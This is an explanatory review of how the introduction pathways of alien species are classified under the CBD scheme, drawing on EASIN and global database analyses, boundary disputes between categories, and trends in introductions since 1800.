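Permits, levies and liability rules depend on knowing how a species arrived. Usually nobody saw it arrive, so an assessor has to infer the pathway years later from the species' biology, the place where it was first found and what others have written about it. For most alien plants and animals in Europe, assessors can name at least one pathway, but they often struggle to choose between neighbouring subcategories. For many microorganisms, they have found no evidence of any pathway.

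### Converting the EU's records

Most of the evidence comes from the European Alien Species Information Network (EASIN), the database that supports the EU's 2014 regulation. EASIN had its own list of 20 subcategories, which European Commission researchers compared with the CBD's 44. Tsiamis, Cardoso and Gervasini (2017) reported in *The European Alien Species Information Network on the Convention on Biological Diversity* that only ten subcategories matched exactly. About 5,500 species, or 51 per cent of those with a recorded pathway, had no direct match in the CBD scheme. By contrast, the databases in the CBD's own trial had matched at least 79 per cent of their data.

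Much of the shortfall came from a single EASIN label, "trade of contaminated commodities", which covered about 3,400 species and could correspond to any of the CBD's ten contaminant subcategories. The match was therefore good for vertebrates (80 per cent) and fair for plants (66 per cent), but poor for invertebrates (28 per cent) and almost zero for fungi (1 per cent). These figures measure how detailed the old records were, not whether they were right.

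*Guidance for interpretation of CBD categories on introduction pathways* (Harrower, Scalera and colleagues, 2017) describes the three steps of the conversion. The Commission's team first carried over the direct matches. It then split some broad labels by a simple trait, so that "game animals" became hunting if they lived on land and fishery if they lived in water. Finally, an expert had to go back to the literature for the remaining species, which numbered just over 4,000.

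### What the experts could establish

In *Applying the Convention on Biological Diversity Pathway Classification to alien species*, Pergl, Brundu and colleagues (2020) report the results of this last step for 4,169 species, about 30 per cent of the EASIN catalogue. These were the difficult cases, because species with an obvious match had already been removed, so the results probably overstate how hard the scheme is to use for an average species.

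Specialists in each group of organisms searched scientific papers, databases and unpublished reports, and had to give at least one reference for every pathway they recorded. If they found nothing about a species in Europe, they could infer a pathway from its history elsewhere or from a close relative. A second specialist then agreed or disagreed with each assignment and could add pathways, and other specialists in the same field reviewed the results.

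The specialists also rated their confidence in each assignment as high, intermediate or low, based on the quality of the source and the evidence. Confidence is high if a peer-reviewed paper documents a species arriving in Europe on a particular carrier. It is intermediate if such a paper only reports plants growing near a botanical garden, because that evidence is indirect. It is always low for a guess based on similar species, whatever the source.

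The team found at least one pathway for 3,782 species, or 91 per cent. The 387 failures included 327 of the 567 fungi and other microorganisms assessed, but only 60 of the 3,602 other species, or less than 2 per cent. Fungi and pathogens also had the largest share of low confidence ratings, while most ratings for vertebrates and plants were intermediate or high. People often import vertebrates and plants on purpose and leave records of doing so, whereas fungi can arrive unnoticed and go unrecorded.

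The pathway recorded for a species in the database may be wrong. The specialists inferred the pathways of many insects and other land arthropods from their diets. They reasoned that an insect that feeds on a certain plant probably arrived with it, so they recorded the insect as a contaminant. Border inspectors had intercepted only a few of these animals on the supposed route. Pergl and colleagues therefore suspect that the data understate the number of stowaways, since a plant-eating insect can also crawl into a container. Natural spread is probably even more under-recorded, because the team entered it only where a source mentioned it.

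Species that arrive by ship pose a different problem, as Tsiamis and colleagues had warned that even experts would find it hard to tell whether a marine species came in ballast water or on a hull. The data from Pergl and colleagues list pathways into Europe for 620 marine and freshwater invertebrates. They include ballast water for 381 species and hull fouling for 341, so at least 102 must have both. Some may have arrived both ways, but an assessor who can't tell which is right will also tend to record both, and the database doesn't distinguish the two cases.

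### Rules for hard cases

The specialists worked from the guidance by Harrower and colleagues, which IUCN was preparing for the Commission at the same time. Four of its five authors also took part in the EASIN assessment, so many of the rules answer questions that came up during that work. Besides the rule that the purpose of the import separates releases from escapes, three of them settle most of the common disputes:

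- When two subcategories overlap, the narrower one takes precedence. A mink from a fur farm goes under fur farms, although mink are also farmed animals.
- A stowaway belongs to whatever it got into or out of. A rat that hides in a shipping container goes under containers, even if the container crosses the sea on a ship.
- A passenger has its own pathway, separate from its host's. Some experts had put insects under forestry because they arrived on plantation trees. The trees' pathway is forestry, but the insects are contaminants.

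The guidance is less clear about biological control in glasshouses. Harrower and colleagues first advise recording an introduction as an escape if the glasshouse has measures to keep the insects in. Later in the same paragraph, they advise recording every introduction for biological control as a release, including those in glasshouses, so two careful readers could reasonably classify the same introduction differently.

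The experts also disagreed about how to distinguish contaminants from stowaways, because some species are usually found on certain goods but can live without them. Harrower and colleagues decide such cases by the species' ecological tie to the goods, whereas Pergl and colleagues classify the species as a contaminant if the thing carrying it is itself a traded good and as a stowaway if that thing is only a carrier.

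The second test is easier to apply, because it is easier to look up whether people trade in something than whether a beetle could survive without it. But the two tests can give different results. The Asian longhorned beetle bores into wood and has travelled around the world in wooden packaging. Its dependence on wood suggests that it is a contaminant, but under the traded-good test it is a stowaway, which is how Harrower and colleagues list it.

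Their examples do not consistently follow either test. King snakes that travel with ornamental olive trees are listed as contaminants, although they live on the ground and only hide near the trunk. The delicate skink, an Australian lizard that reached New Zealand in a shipment of wooden railway sleepers, is listed as a stowaway. Both reptiles were hiding among traded goods that they didn't need, so both would be stowaways under the ecological test and contaminants under the traded-good test.

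### An aquarium fish in a pond

If someone tips an unwanted tropical fish into a pond, the fish counts as an escape, like the terrapin, because it was imported to be kept in a tank. Its subcategory is pets and aquarium species. None of the questions in the guidance is about how the fish got from the tank to the pond, so it would get the same label if a flood had washed it out.

Harrower and colleagues call the dumping a "facilitated escape", though they accept that this may seem counterintuitive. They say the same of mink that animal rights activists let out of fur farms. They classify both by the purpose of the import because it shows which trade brought the animal into the country, and so which businesses a government needs to deal with.

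Pergl and colleagues think this classification is wrong for aquarium species, because owners usually release them on purpose. They contrast these releases with *Caulerpa taxifolia*, a tropical seaweed that entered the Mediterranean from a public aquarium in Monaco in 1984, possibly in the outflow water. A filter on the outflow might have stopped the seaweed, but no equipment will prevent owners from releasing species deliberately.

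The label matters because it can affect whom officials approach. According to Pergl and colleagues, measures against escapes mostly involve the trade, through voluntary codes of conduct or limits on imports and sales, while measures against releases target owners, through public campaigns or the registration of captive animals. If an aquarium fish that its owner put in a pond is classified as an escape, officials may focus on importers and shops and never tell owners what to do with unwanted fish. A country could also report no releases of aquarium fish when owners were regularly putting them in ponds.

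Pergl and colleagues propose a new subcategory of release for pets and aquarium species. They acknowledge that this would go against the principle of choosing the category by the purpose of the import, and that it could cause more confusion than it removed unless it were part of a systematic revision.

Recording why the animal was imported in one field and how it got out in another would avoid the choice. Harrower and colleagues already recommend adding a short description of the specifics to each record. With both facts, a government could see that limits on imports would reduce both dumping and accidents, secure tanks would prevent only accidents, and a campaign aimed at owners would mainly prevent dumping.

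### Floating litter, bilge water and garden plants

After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, living colonies of a bryozoan, a small animal that grows in crusts on hard surfaces, crossed the Pacific on floating debris and reached Hawaii and North America. Pergl and colleagues would record such arrivals as stowaways, under "other means of transport", because people made the debris and the animals could not have crossed so quickly without it. However, ocean currents carried the debris, which suggests unaided spread. The choice between stowaway and unaided spread can decide whether a species counts as alien at all, since natural drift alone does not make it one.

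A smaller disagreement concerns organisms carried in bilge water, which collects in the bottom of a boat. Harrower and colleagues place them under hitchhikers on ships. Pergl and colleagues describe the existing scheme as placing them under ballast water, but would prefer "other means of transport". All three are stowaway subcategories, so the disagreement doesn't matter to anyone who needs only the main category.

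Garden plants are hard to assign to either "horticulture" or "ornamental purpose other than horticulture". The guidance separates the two by place of escape. A shrub that spreads from a commercial nursery belongs to horticulture, and the same shrub spreading from a private garden is ornamental. The risks differ greatly, since a careful grower can contain plants that would easily escape from a garden, but old records often show only that people grew the plant for decoration. In the EASIN assessment, specialists recorded 201 plants as ornamental introductions to Europe and 47 as horticultural, but the combined total is more reliable than the split.

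### Would clearer definitions be enough?

Some of these problems come from poor wording and others from missing evidence. Faulkner, Hulme and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the introduction pathways of alien species*, argue that the subcategories also have deeper faults. They set out five properties that a pathway classification needs, and judge the six categories and 44 subcategories separately.

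| Property | What it requires | Six categories | 44 subcategories | Problem with the subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible | Categories are no more detailed than the available data | Yes | Partly | Records rarely separate ballast water from hull fouling |
| Actionable | Each category links to a specific intervention | Yes | Partly | Only 14 have an international management tool of their own |
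| General | Categories work for all regions, habitats and organisms | Yes | No | Many suit only one kind of organism or habitat |
| Equivalent | No category is part of another at the same level | Yes | No | Fur farms are a subset of farmed animals |
| Distinct | Users can easily tell categories apart | Yes | Uncertain | Few people have tested the new definitions |

The second property is especially important because the subcategories are meant to help governments tailor their controls. For example, several subcategories cover organisms that arrive on plants, but governments manage them all with the same international plant health standards, so managers have to recombine records that analysts had to separate.

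Faulkner and colleagues attribute the subcategories' faults to the older lists they were based on, which drew mostly on European and global data. The subcategories fit South Africa less well. About 8 per cent of its introductions with a known pathway fit only in an "other" subcategory, and ten of the 44 subcategories have no South African introductions. Traders in traditional medicine there bring in live plant material through informal markets, which leave few records. Some of these plants would be classified under horticulture, but rules written for commercial nurseries would not work in those markets. Even in Europe, *Alien plants of Europe* reports that most alien plants fall under a few subcategories and that several contain none.

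The perfect score for the six categories looks generous. Hulme, who led the work that produced them, co-wrote the paper, and the score is based on researchers having used the categories successfully in many regions and habitats. That does not show that the categories are easy to tell apart. The EASIN experts had trouble separating releases from escapes and contaminants from stowaways, all four of which are main categories.

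Faulkner and colleagues consider refining the scheme, replacing it, or letting each country or region develop its own. They prefer a hybrid in which every country reports internationally under the six categories but chooses subcategories that suit its management. This would keep global comparisons possible at the category level, where the data are best. It would also make detailed comparisons between countries harder, although enabling them was one of the reasons for having a common list.

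Pergl and colleagues, writing in the same journal issue, are more optimistic. They consider the scheme robust across many kinds of organism and think it mainly needs better descriptions of the subcategories, each with a short name, a concise description and a full definition. They would also adjust a few boundaries. For instance, they would split "seed contaminant" by whether the seed is for planting or for food or animal feed, because weeds among seed for planting are much more likely to end up growing in a field.

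Better definitions would help with bilge water and the two hiding reptiles, where people know what happened and disagree only about what to call it. They would not help when nobody knows whether a species crossed the ocean as a larva inside a ship or as a colony on its hull, or with most of the 327 microorganisms, for which the specialists had no evidence to go on. The hybrid has an advantage in these cases because it allows a coarser label. An assessor who knows only that a species came by ship can record "stowaway" without guessing.

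Definitions also help only if people read them. The guidance is more than 90 pages long, and Pergl and colleagues found little evidence in the scientific literature that researchers were using it with the scheme. Faulkner and colleagues doubt that many countries will take the time to learn its finer distinctions. Databases can at least share the same wording, because TDWG makes the definitions in its vocabulary binding on anyone who uses the standard.

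### Do independent assessors agree?

No published study appears to have measured how often two people independently assign a species to the same pathway. In the EASIN project's review, each reviewer saw the first expert's answer before judging it, so the review did not test independent agreement. Pergl and colleagues also do not report how often reviewers disagreed.

Harrower and colleagues expected experts' classifications to vary widely wherever the categories were ambiguous. Experts in the EASIN project dealt with this by discussing difficult cases and agreeing on an answer. This makes one database more consistent, but another team could agree on a different answer. *The Cyprus Database of Alien Species (CyDAS)* copied the pathways of many species from EASIN, but removed unaided spread for some species judged unable to disperse far enough. That change was sensible because Cyprus is an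 island and EASIN's pathways apply to Europe as a whole. Copying can also carry one team's judgements, including any mistakes, into other databases.

*How repeatable is the Environmental Impact Classification of Alien Taxa (EICAT)?* compares two independent assessments of amphibians under a related scheme, which ranks alien species by the environmental harm they do. The assessors gave most species a similar maximum level of harm but differed more on the details. Most of the differences arose because they had searched the literature differently, and only a third of the references appeared in both assessments.

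Pathways might well show the same pattern, with good agreement on the six categories and less on the subcategories, but this is a guess based on a different task. Faulkner and colleagues recommend that several people classify the same data before governments adopt any new scheme. The existing scheme could be tested the same way. Giving half the assessors identical sources and having the other half find their own would also show how much disagreement comes from the definitions and how much from the evidence each person finds.

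## How should spread after the first arrival be classified?

A species often spreads across a continent by a different pathway from the one that brought it there. The zebra mussel reached the North American Great Lakes from Europe in the 1980s in ships' ballast water. *Primary and secondary invasion pathways*, a 2026 preprint by Canavan, Avery and colleagues, describes how the mussel then travelled between inland lakes attached to the hulls, motors, anchors and trailers of pleasure boats. Waterfowl and fish also carried some of its larvae.

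The CBD scheme classifies the mussel as a stowaway on both the ships and the boats. A database that lists only the main category therefore shows one pathway, although a government has to deal with both ship operators, who control ballast water, and private owners of pleasure boats, who make an estimated 11 million trips a year in the Great Lakes. The subcategories separate ballast water from hull fouling, but they don't show whether a boat came from another continent or from the next lake.

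Natural spread within a country fits the scheme even less well, because the only subcategory of unaided spread covers movement across borders. The list has no subcategory, for example, for a larva that a duck carries between two lakes in Michigan.

These later movements can determine how fast an invasion spreads. In North America, the spongy moth spreads about 2.5 km a year when its caterpillars drift on silk threads in the wind. It can spread more than 20 km a year where people move its eggs on vehicles, outdoor equipment and firewood. A record of how the moth first reached the continent would not show that firewood needs checking.

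### Is a species alien if it arrived by itself?

Ecologists disagree about whether some species that reach a new area on their own are alien. Gilroy, Avery and Lockwood (2016), in *Seeking International Agreement on What it Means To be "Native"*, argue that a species should count as non-native only if people transported it directly, whether deliberately or by accident on a ship, truck or aircraft. A species that arrived on its own would count as native, even if people had warmed the climate, planted the forest it lives in or dug the canal it swam through.

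This proposal would no longer count corridors as a way a species can become alien, but it would still count unaided spread. If people transported the founders of a population, their descendants stay non-native wherever they go, so a raccoon dog from such a population would still be non-native after walking into a new country.

Gilroy and colleagues object to the corridor category mainly because nobody has defined "infrastructure" clearly. The barred owl spread into western North America, where it harms the native spotted owl, after people suppressed fires and planted trees. To decide whether the barred owl came through a corridor, an official would have to judge whether planted woodland is infrastructure. Conservationists sometimes plant woodland so that species can move through it.

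They are also concerned about species that need to move to survive climate change. Laws usually protect newcomers that count as native, whereas non-native ones tend to end up on watch lists or in control programmes. A government could still control a harmful native species. The US Fish and Wildlife Service, for example, has run an experimental programme to control barred owls.

Hulme, Bacher and colleagues (2016) call the proposal "not only unworkable but also unwise" in *Blurring Alien Introduction Pathways Risks Losing the Focus on Invasive Species Policy*. They consider it unworkable because many species arrive by several pathways. If some fish of a species swim through a canal and others travel in ballast water, the species cannot simply be classified as native.

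Critics consider it unwise to count species that spread through canals as native until they do damage, because this would weaken prevention. Over 40 per cent of Europe's alien marine species arrived through canals, and officials often can't tell which species will become pests until after they arrive. Governments would therefore be left with expensive pest control. Classifying these species as alien might instead require canal builders to show in advance that a project will not cause invasions. It would also support making a country pay when it lets an alien species spread to its neighbours.

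Gilroy and colleagues would count ruddy ducks and grey squirrels as non-native in every country they reach, because people brought both species to Europe from North America. Hulme and colleagues therefore misdescribe the proposal when they say it also gives native status to unaided spread, and their objection that ruddy ducks have reached Spain and that grey squirrels could spread from Italy doesn't apply to it. The two groups disagree only about species that move by themselves from their native range, mainly through canals and other corridors.

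Hulme and colleagues have the stronger practical case on canals, because officials often don't know whether a fish swam through a canal or came on a ship. Under the present scheme, a wrong guess puts the fish in the wrong pathway but still classifies it as alien, whereas under the proposal it would change the fish's legal status. The problem of a species with several pathways can be overcome, since Gilroy and colleagues assess populations, and one population can be native while another is not.

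Gilroy and colleagues suggest a "smoking gun" rule for unclear cases, under which researchers presume direct transport if a species turns up mainly around ports, airports or roads. This could work for a beetle found beside an airport, but it would work badly for species that may have spread through canals, because ships also use canals and a fish that swam through one might well turn up near a port.

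The argument about canal builders is less convincing. A government could make developers assess every species that a canal might let through, whatever it called them. The label matters mainly because invasive species laws often cover only alien species. Gilroy and colleagues read the EU's 2014 regulation as applying only to direct transport. However, the regulation defines introduction as movement "as a consequence of human intervention", which seems broad enough to include swimming through a canal. It does exclude species that migrate naturally in response to environmental changes.

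Hulme later helped develop a compromise. In *A Conceptual Framework for Range-Expanding Species that Track Human-Induced Environmental Change*, Essl, Dullinger and colleagues (2019) propose the term "neonative" for species that spread naturally into new areas because people have changed the environment. The barred owl seems to fit the term. Species that arrive through canals would still be classified as alien.

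Under the new term, assessors no longer need to classify planted woodland as infrastructure, but they must show that human-caused change helped the species to expand. Essl and colleagues accept that the data for this are often missing. They suggest a minimum expansion of about 100 km for species moving north or south, so that ordinary fluctuations at the edge of a range don't count. They leave open whether to include expansions from before 1950.

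One critic argued that a species' origin makes no relevant biological or ecological difference, and Essl and colleagues defended the term against this argument in a 2020 reply. Hoffmann and Courchamp (2016) accept the distinction between human-assisted and natural arrival for policy, but argue that it reflects human values and may not suit science, because species that arrive either way face the same barriers to survival and reproduction.

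### Classifying the movement instead of the species

A government can also record how an organism moved without deciding whether it is native. Faulkner, Hulme and Wilson (2024), in *Harder, better, faster, stronger?*, extend the six categories to all kinds of dispersal, by native and alien species alike. They use three broad groups:

- Active dispersal by humans: people carry the organism, deliberately or not.
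- Human-mediated natural dispersal: nobody carries the organism, but human activity makes the movement possible.
- Natural dispersal: the organism moves without either kind of human help.

*The spread of non-native species* lists ten mechanisms within these groups. The table paraphrases each one and adds its nearest CBD category. Most of the examples come from Canavan and colleagues.

| Mechanism | Nearest CBD category | Example |
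|---|---|---|
| People move the organism to release it | Release | Anglers stock a lake with sport fish without permission |
| People move it for captivity or cultivation | Escape | Gardeners share ornamental plants |
| It travels accidentally with a commodity | Contaminant | Fire ants travel in hay bales |
| It travels accidentally on a means of transport | Stowaway | Spotted lanternfly eggs travel on trucks and trains |
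| It moves along a human-built corridor | Corridor | Fish swim through a canal |
| A human-made object carries it | Stowaway or unaided | Small marine animals drift on plastic litter |
| A living thing that people introduced carries it | Unaided | Argentine ants carry the seeds of an invasive shrub in Australia |
| Wind, water or another natural force carries it | Unaided | A flood washes pieces of Japanese knotweed downstream |
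| A native animal carries it | Unaided | Birds spread lantana seeds |
| It moves by its own effort | Unaided | Asian longhorned beetles fly to new trees |

Most of the added detail concerns unaided spread. The new scheme also has a mechanism for organisms carried on drifting human-made objects, such as the bryozoans that crossed the Pacific on tsunami debris.

The Centre for Invasion Biology, a South African research centre where Faulkner used to work, explains that the scheme links each mechanism to a responsible party and to actions that would promote or limit the movement. A conservation agency may want to help a threatened native species reach cooler habitat while keeping an alien species out of the same valley. The agency could also record that a barred owl moved by its own effort without first settling the dispute over its status.

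The extra detail makes old records of unaided spread harder to convert, because assessors would need to find out whether wind, water or an animal carried each species, and many records don't include this. The ten mechanisms also don't separate the zebra mussel's two main routes, ballast water and boat trailers, because both involve accidental transport.

### Primary and secondary pathways

Canavan and colleagues call a pathway primary if it brings a species across a political or natural boundary into a new region, and secondary if it moves the species within that region after it arrives. The mussel's Atlantic crossing was primary, and its journeys between American lakes were secondary. A later shipment of mussels from another invaded country would also be primary, because it would cross a new boundary.

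Secondary movement can begin before a species has established itself, so a scheme that placed all spread after establishment would leave some of it out. In 2021 the US Fish and Wildlife Service reported that zebra mussels had contaminated "moss balls", which are balls of green algae for aquariums. Suppliers in Ukraine had shipped the balls to pet shops across the United States, so the mussels had already spread around the country without needing to found a wild population first.

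Primary pathways tend to pass through a limited number of ports and airports, where a national agency can inspect goods, whereas secondary pathways run along thousands of roads and rivers under many authorities. In the southern United States, for example, federal officials set quarantines for the red imported fire ant and regulate shipments between states, while state and local officials inspect goods and organise treatment. Whole colonies can also float across state lines during floods.

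The label depends on which boundary the government chooses. The journeys below are hypothetical.

| Journey | Boundary around each state or EU country | Boundary around the whole US or EU | Natural barrier as boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beetle travels in wooden packaging from China to France | Primary | Primary | Primary |
| A beetle travels in firewood from France to Germany | Primary | Secondary | Secondary |
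| A mussel travels on a trailer from Michigan to Utah | Primary | Secondary | Primary, because it crosses the continental divide |
| A mussel travels on a trailer between two lakes in Michigan | Secondary | Secondary | Secondary |

When a beetle spreads from France to Germany, the German government might call the event primary because the beetle is new to Germany and the government now has to deal with it, while the European Commission might call it secondary because the beetle was already in the EU. Island nations such as Iceland and Cuba mostly avoid this problem because their political and natural boundaries coincide.

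Canavan and colleagues accept that the distinction is not always clear or useful. They offer it as a practical aid that works best where the boundary separates different biosecurity systems. By that test, the EU's outer border is usually the better choice for goods, because most can move between member states without border checks. A national boundary is more useful for deciding which government must report or contain the beetle. A database could serve both purposes if it recorded where each journey began and ended and let users apply their own boundary.

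Unaided spread is also hard to classify. If the boundary is a national border, a raccoon dog that walks into a new country has arrived by a primary pathway. Yet *The spread of non-native species* describes spread as always secondary. Someone comparing two databases would need to check how each one uses "primary" and "secondary".

The new distinction also doesn't settle how to use the six categories. Canavan and colleagues classify lantana as spreading by corridor when road construction and maintenance crews carry its seeds. Under the CBD definition, an organism in a corridor must move by itself, so contaminant or stowaway would fit better.

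### What the law covers

The EU's 2014 regulation covers both introduction and spread within the Union, whether intentional or not, according to the European Parliament's summary. For example, its ban on transporting listed species applies even within a single country. Canavan and colleagues say the regulation lacks clear guidance on managing secondary pathways. The regulation defines pathways as routes of "introduction and spread" without separating the two.

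In the United States, a 2016 executive order defines a pathway as a process that moves non-native species "into a new ecosystem". This could cover a mussel's movement from one lake to the next, but the order doesn't specify which boundaries matter. Canavan and colleagues add that it omits unaided dispersal. By contrast, the National Invasive Species Information Center's *Pathways*, a US government web page, counts wind and currents as natural pathways. An agency could therefore classify a flood as a pathway or not, depending on which federal text it followed.

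Canavan and colleagues want laws and classification schemes to treat primary and secondary pathways separately. They give examples of damaging spread, but no comparison showing that countries control invasions better when they separate the two. American authorities already inspect boats and quarantine fire ants without a legal definition of a secondary pathway. A separate category for secondary pathways could still help by showing which movements no authority is responsible for.

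South Africa already reports introduction pathways separately from pathways within the country. The draft status report for 2025, by the country's national biodiversity institute (SANBI) and the Centre for Invasion Biology, has an indicator for each.

Even with better categories, researchers would lack data on secondary spread. Governments track international cargo much more closely than domestic journeys, so researchers often estimate this spread from traffic or trade volumes without observing any organisms. They rarely know which roads or lakes carry the most risk. Canavan and colleagues suggest sampling trucks at weighing stations, railway cars at depots and containers at their domestic destinations. The equivalent for the zebra mussel would be to check trailers at boat ramps and record which lake each boat came from.

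## Which pathways bring the most species?

Researchers know more about how species first reach a country than about how they spread afterwards, so they can compare the pathways of first arrival. Escape accounts for many more species than any other pathway, mostly because of garden plants. But the ranking varies between groups of organisms, and nearly a third of the records don't give a pathway.

McGrannachan, Pagad and McGeoch (2021), in *A multiregional assessment of transnational pathways of introduction*, counted 18,746 introduction events between 1300 and 2017, involving 4,832 alien species in 101 countries. Each event is the first record of one species in one country. The data came from the Global Register of Introduced and Invasive Species, a collection of national checklists run by IUCN's specialist group. They included only dated events and classified them using the guidance by Harrower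 and colleagues.

| Category | Events | Share of all events | Share without the unknown events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | 7,094 | 37.8% | 55.8% |
| Unknown | 6,035 | 32.2% | – |
| Contaminant | 1,982 | 10.6% | 15.6% |
| Stowaway | 1,581 | 8.4% | 12.4% |
| Release | 1,078 | 5.8% | 8.5% |
| Corridor | 828 | 4.4% | 6.5% |
| Unaided | 148 | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Horticulture accounts for 3,581 events, 19 per cent of the total and half of all escapes. With other ornamental planting, it makes up 22 per cent of the total. Agriculture comes next with 1,193 events, followed by aquaculture with 1,010. Pets and aquarium species, whose classification is disputed, account for only 288. Ships carried about four fifths of the stowaways, split almost equally between ballast water, hull fouling and other places on board.

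Roy and colleagues also find that horticulture is responsible for 46 per cent of invasive plants worldwide. They call international trade the most important pathway overall. This is compatible with escape leading the table, because trade is a broader category that includes garden plants sold across borders, the insects that travel on them and much of the shipping that carries stowaways.

### The unknown third

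Leaving out the unknown events raises escape's share from 38 to 56 per cent. That calculation assumes that the unknown events divide between the pathways in the same way as the known ones. This is unlikely because, as Pergl and colleagues suggested in their European assessment, deliberate imports are much more likely to leave records than accidental arrivals.

In the counts by McGrannachan and colleagues, some records name a category but no subcategory. Subtracting the subcategory totals from the category totals shows that about 42 per cent of contaminants have no subcategory, compared with 14 per cent of stowaways and 1 per cent of escapes. If subcategories are missing mostly for accidental arrivals, the species with no recorded pathway at all are probably mostly accidental arrivals too.

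Escape's true share is therefore probably below 56 per cent. If the known records are right, it is at least 38 per cent, which would be its share if none of the unknown events were escapes. Contaminants would overtake escapes only if they made up at least 85 per cent of the unknown events, so escape's first place in this dataset is fairly secure.

The balance between intentional and unintentional introductions is less certain. McGrannachan and colleagues report that 56 per cent of events were unintentional, but they count all 6,035 unknown events as unintentional. Without these, 64 per cent were intentional and 36 per cent unintentional. The unintentional share is probably between 36 and 56 per cent, since the unknown events are likely to include many unintentional introductions but also some undocumented deliberate imports. More than 80 per cent of the unknown events would have to be unintentional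 for unintentional introductions to be the majority.

"Intentional" in these figures means that people imported the organism on purpose, so it includes garden plants that later escaped. Releases, the only introductions in which people wanted the organism in the wild, make up about 8 per cent of events with a known category.

### Plants, animals and microorganisms

The overall shares also depend on which organisms a database contains. *Assessing patterns in introduction pathways of alien species by linking major invasion databases* (Saul, Roy and colleagues, 2017) combined DAISIE, the European database from the CBD's trial, with an expanded version of the GISD, the global one. The combined data included pathways for 8,323 species, nearly half of them plants.

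| Group | Species | Main pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 3,950 | Escape (82 per cent of species), then release |
| Vertebrates | 1,822 | Escape, then release |
| Invertebrates | 2,203 | Contaminant or stowaway |
| Algae | 174 | Contaminant or stowaway |
| Fungi | 85 | Contaminant or stowaway |
| Other, mostly microorganisms | 89 | Contaminant or stowaway |

Saul and colleagues combined contaminants and stowaways because they could not reliably tell them apart for 927 of the European species. They note that parasites and pathogens often arrive as contaminants on their hosts, whereas many marine invertebrates arrive as stowaways in ballast water or on hulls. In the EASIN assessment, specialists recorded many plant-eating insects as contaminants too.

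These results mostly agree with the pattern Hulme and colleagues described in 2008. The main difference is that Hulme and colleagues associated vertebrates with release, while Saul and colleagues found escape to be more common among vertebrates.

However, the distinction between release and escape is not very reliable. Saul and colleagues compared how the two databases classified the 460 species they shared, the closest thing to a test of whether separate experts agree. For 31 per cent of the shared plants and 24 per cent of the shared vertebrates, one database recorded a release and the other did not, often recording an escape instead. The disagreements went in both directions, so neither database consistently favoured one label.

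Agreement on most other categories was above 80 per cent for plants, vertebrates and invertebrates. This figure overstates how well the databases match, because it counts them as agreeing when neither records a pathway. Hardly any land plants arrive by canal, for example, so two databases can agree about corridors for almost every plant. Both databases may also be correct in some cases where they disagree, since DAISIE covers only Europe and a species can escape in one region after people deliberately released it in another.

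Regulators should use the figures for the particular group they want to control. People import most alien plants and vertebrates on purpose, so governments can ban individual species. Saul and colleagues recommend controlling whole pathways for invertebrates, algae, fungi and microorganisms, because most of them arrive by accident.

### Ships and the sea

A species' pathway depended more on its taxonomic group than on whether it lived on land, in fresh water or in the sea. Escape was prominent in all three environments in the data from Saul and colleagues. It accounted for almost 70 per cent of marine species in the global dataset, including some that escaped from fish farms. But vertebrates made up more than two thirds of that dataset, so it is a poor guide to the worms, barnacles and sea squirts that arrive with ships.

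A more complete list of marine species gives a very different result. Outinen, Stæhr and colleagues (2026), in *The haunting challenge of the trends and pathway assessments*, reviewed 891 alien species found in EU seas by the end of 2021. They attributed 51 per cent to the stowaway pathway, 20 per cent to unaided spread and 10 per cent to contaminants. Escape and release accounted for about 4 per cent each and corridors for 2 per cent, while the pathway was unknown for 8 per cent. They divided each species with several possible pathways equally among those pathways.

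The corridor share is low partly because of where the EU's border lies. A fish that swims through the Suez Canal usually appears first in the eastern Mediterranean, outside EU waters, and may take years to reach Greece or Italy. If it then arrives on its own, the EU data count it as unaided. By contrast, the count by McGrannachan and colleagues probably understates unaided spread, which makes up less than 1 per cent of its events. Saul and colleagues warn that databases generally fail to record this pathway properly.

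The evidence for the 51 per cent attributed to ships is also weaker than the evidence for unaided spread. Outinen and colleagues had high confidence in only 8 per cent of the ballast water records and 22 per cent of the hull fouling records, compared with 70 per cent of the unaided ones. Unaided spread accounts for nearly half of the high-confidence records, more than any other pathway.

Discarding uncertain records would not necessarily give a better estimate. Biologists can follow a fish along a coast from one country to the next, but they rarely catch a larva leaving a ballast tank, so discarding uncertain records disproportionately removes arrivals by ship, just as discarding unknown events disproportionately removes accidents. The stowaway share is best read as the experts' judgement of what probably happened, based on little direct evidence.

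### Changes since 1800

McGrannachan and colleagues also traced how the totals grew. The table gives the number of events recorded up to each date.

| Up to | Intentional | Unintentional, including unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 553 | 473 |
| 1850 | 1,056 | 951 |
| 1900 | 2,314 | 2,435 |
| 1950 | 4,009 | 5,064 |
| 2000 | 7,313 | 9,279 |
| 2017 | 8,172 | 10,574 |

Intentional introductions outnumbered unintentional ones for most of the nineteenth century. The unintentional total overtook the intentional total in the 1890s and stayed higher, which McGrannachan and colleagues attribute to growing international trade. Trade probably increased the number of unintentional introductions, but the date of the change depends on counting events of unknown category as unintentional. By 2017 the data contained only 4,539 unintentional events with a known category, little more than half the intentional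 total.

The growth of shipping pathways is clearer because it doesn't depend on how the unknown events are classified. McGrannachan and colleagues fitted an exponential trend to the number of new events per decade. If the results are read as annual growth rates, new stowaway events doubled about every 33 years, compared with 63 years for escapes and 69 for contaminants. Corridor events doubled about every 20 years, but from a very low base.

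Escapes from different industries also grew at different rates. Aquaculture events doubled about every 25 years, while escapes from agriculture barely increased each decade. Horticulture grew by a smaller percentage than aquaculture but added far more events because it started from a much larger number. A government that considers both growth rates and totals is therefore less likely to give garden plants too little attention or to overlook fish farms until they become a larger problem.

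The number of alien species is still rising. According to Roy and colleagues, 37 per cent of known alien species were first reported after 1970. If past trends continue, there will be about 36 per cent more alien species in 2050 than in 2005. Canavan and colleagues cite *Biological invasions* (2025), a global assessment of trends and data gaps, which found that new species are establishing at an increasing rate.

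Some of this rise comes from biologists searching more. Outinen and colleagues found that the number of scientific papers on marine invasions began rising steeply in the early 2000s. Discoveries of new species jumped in the Mediterranean in 2003, in the Baltic in 2007 and across EU seas in 2008. More ships and more searching would both produce this pattern, and the data can't show how much each contributed.

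The most recent years have the opposite bias, because a species may live in a country for years before anyone notices it and publishes a record. McGrannachan and colleagues list 1,846 events for 2001 to 2010 but only 308 for later years. They gathered their data in 2016 and 2017, so the delay in recording probably explains most of the drop.

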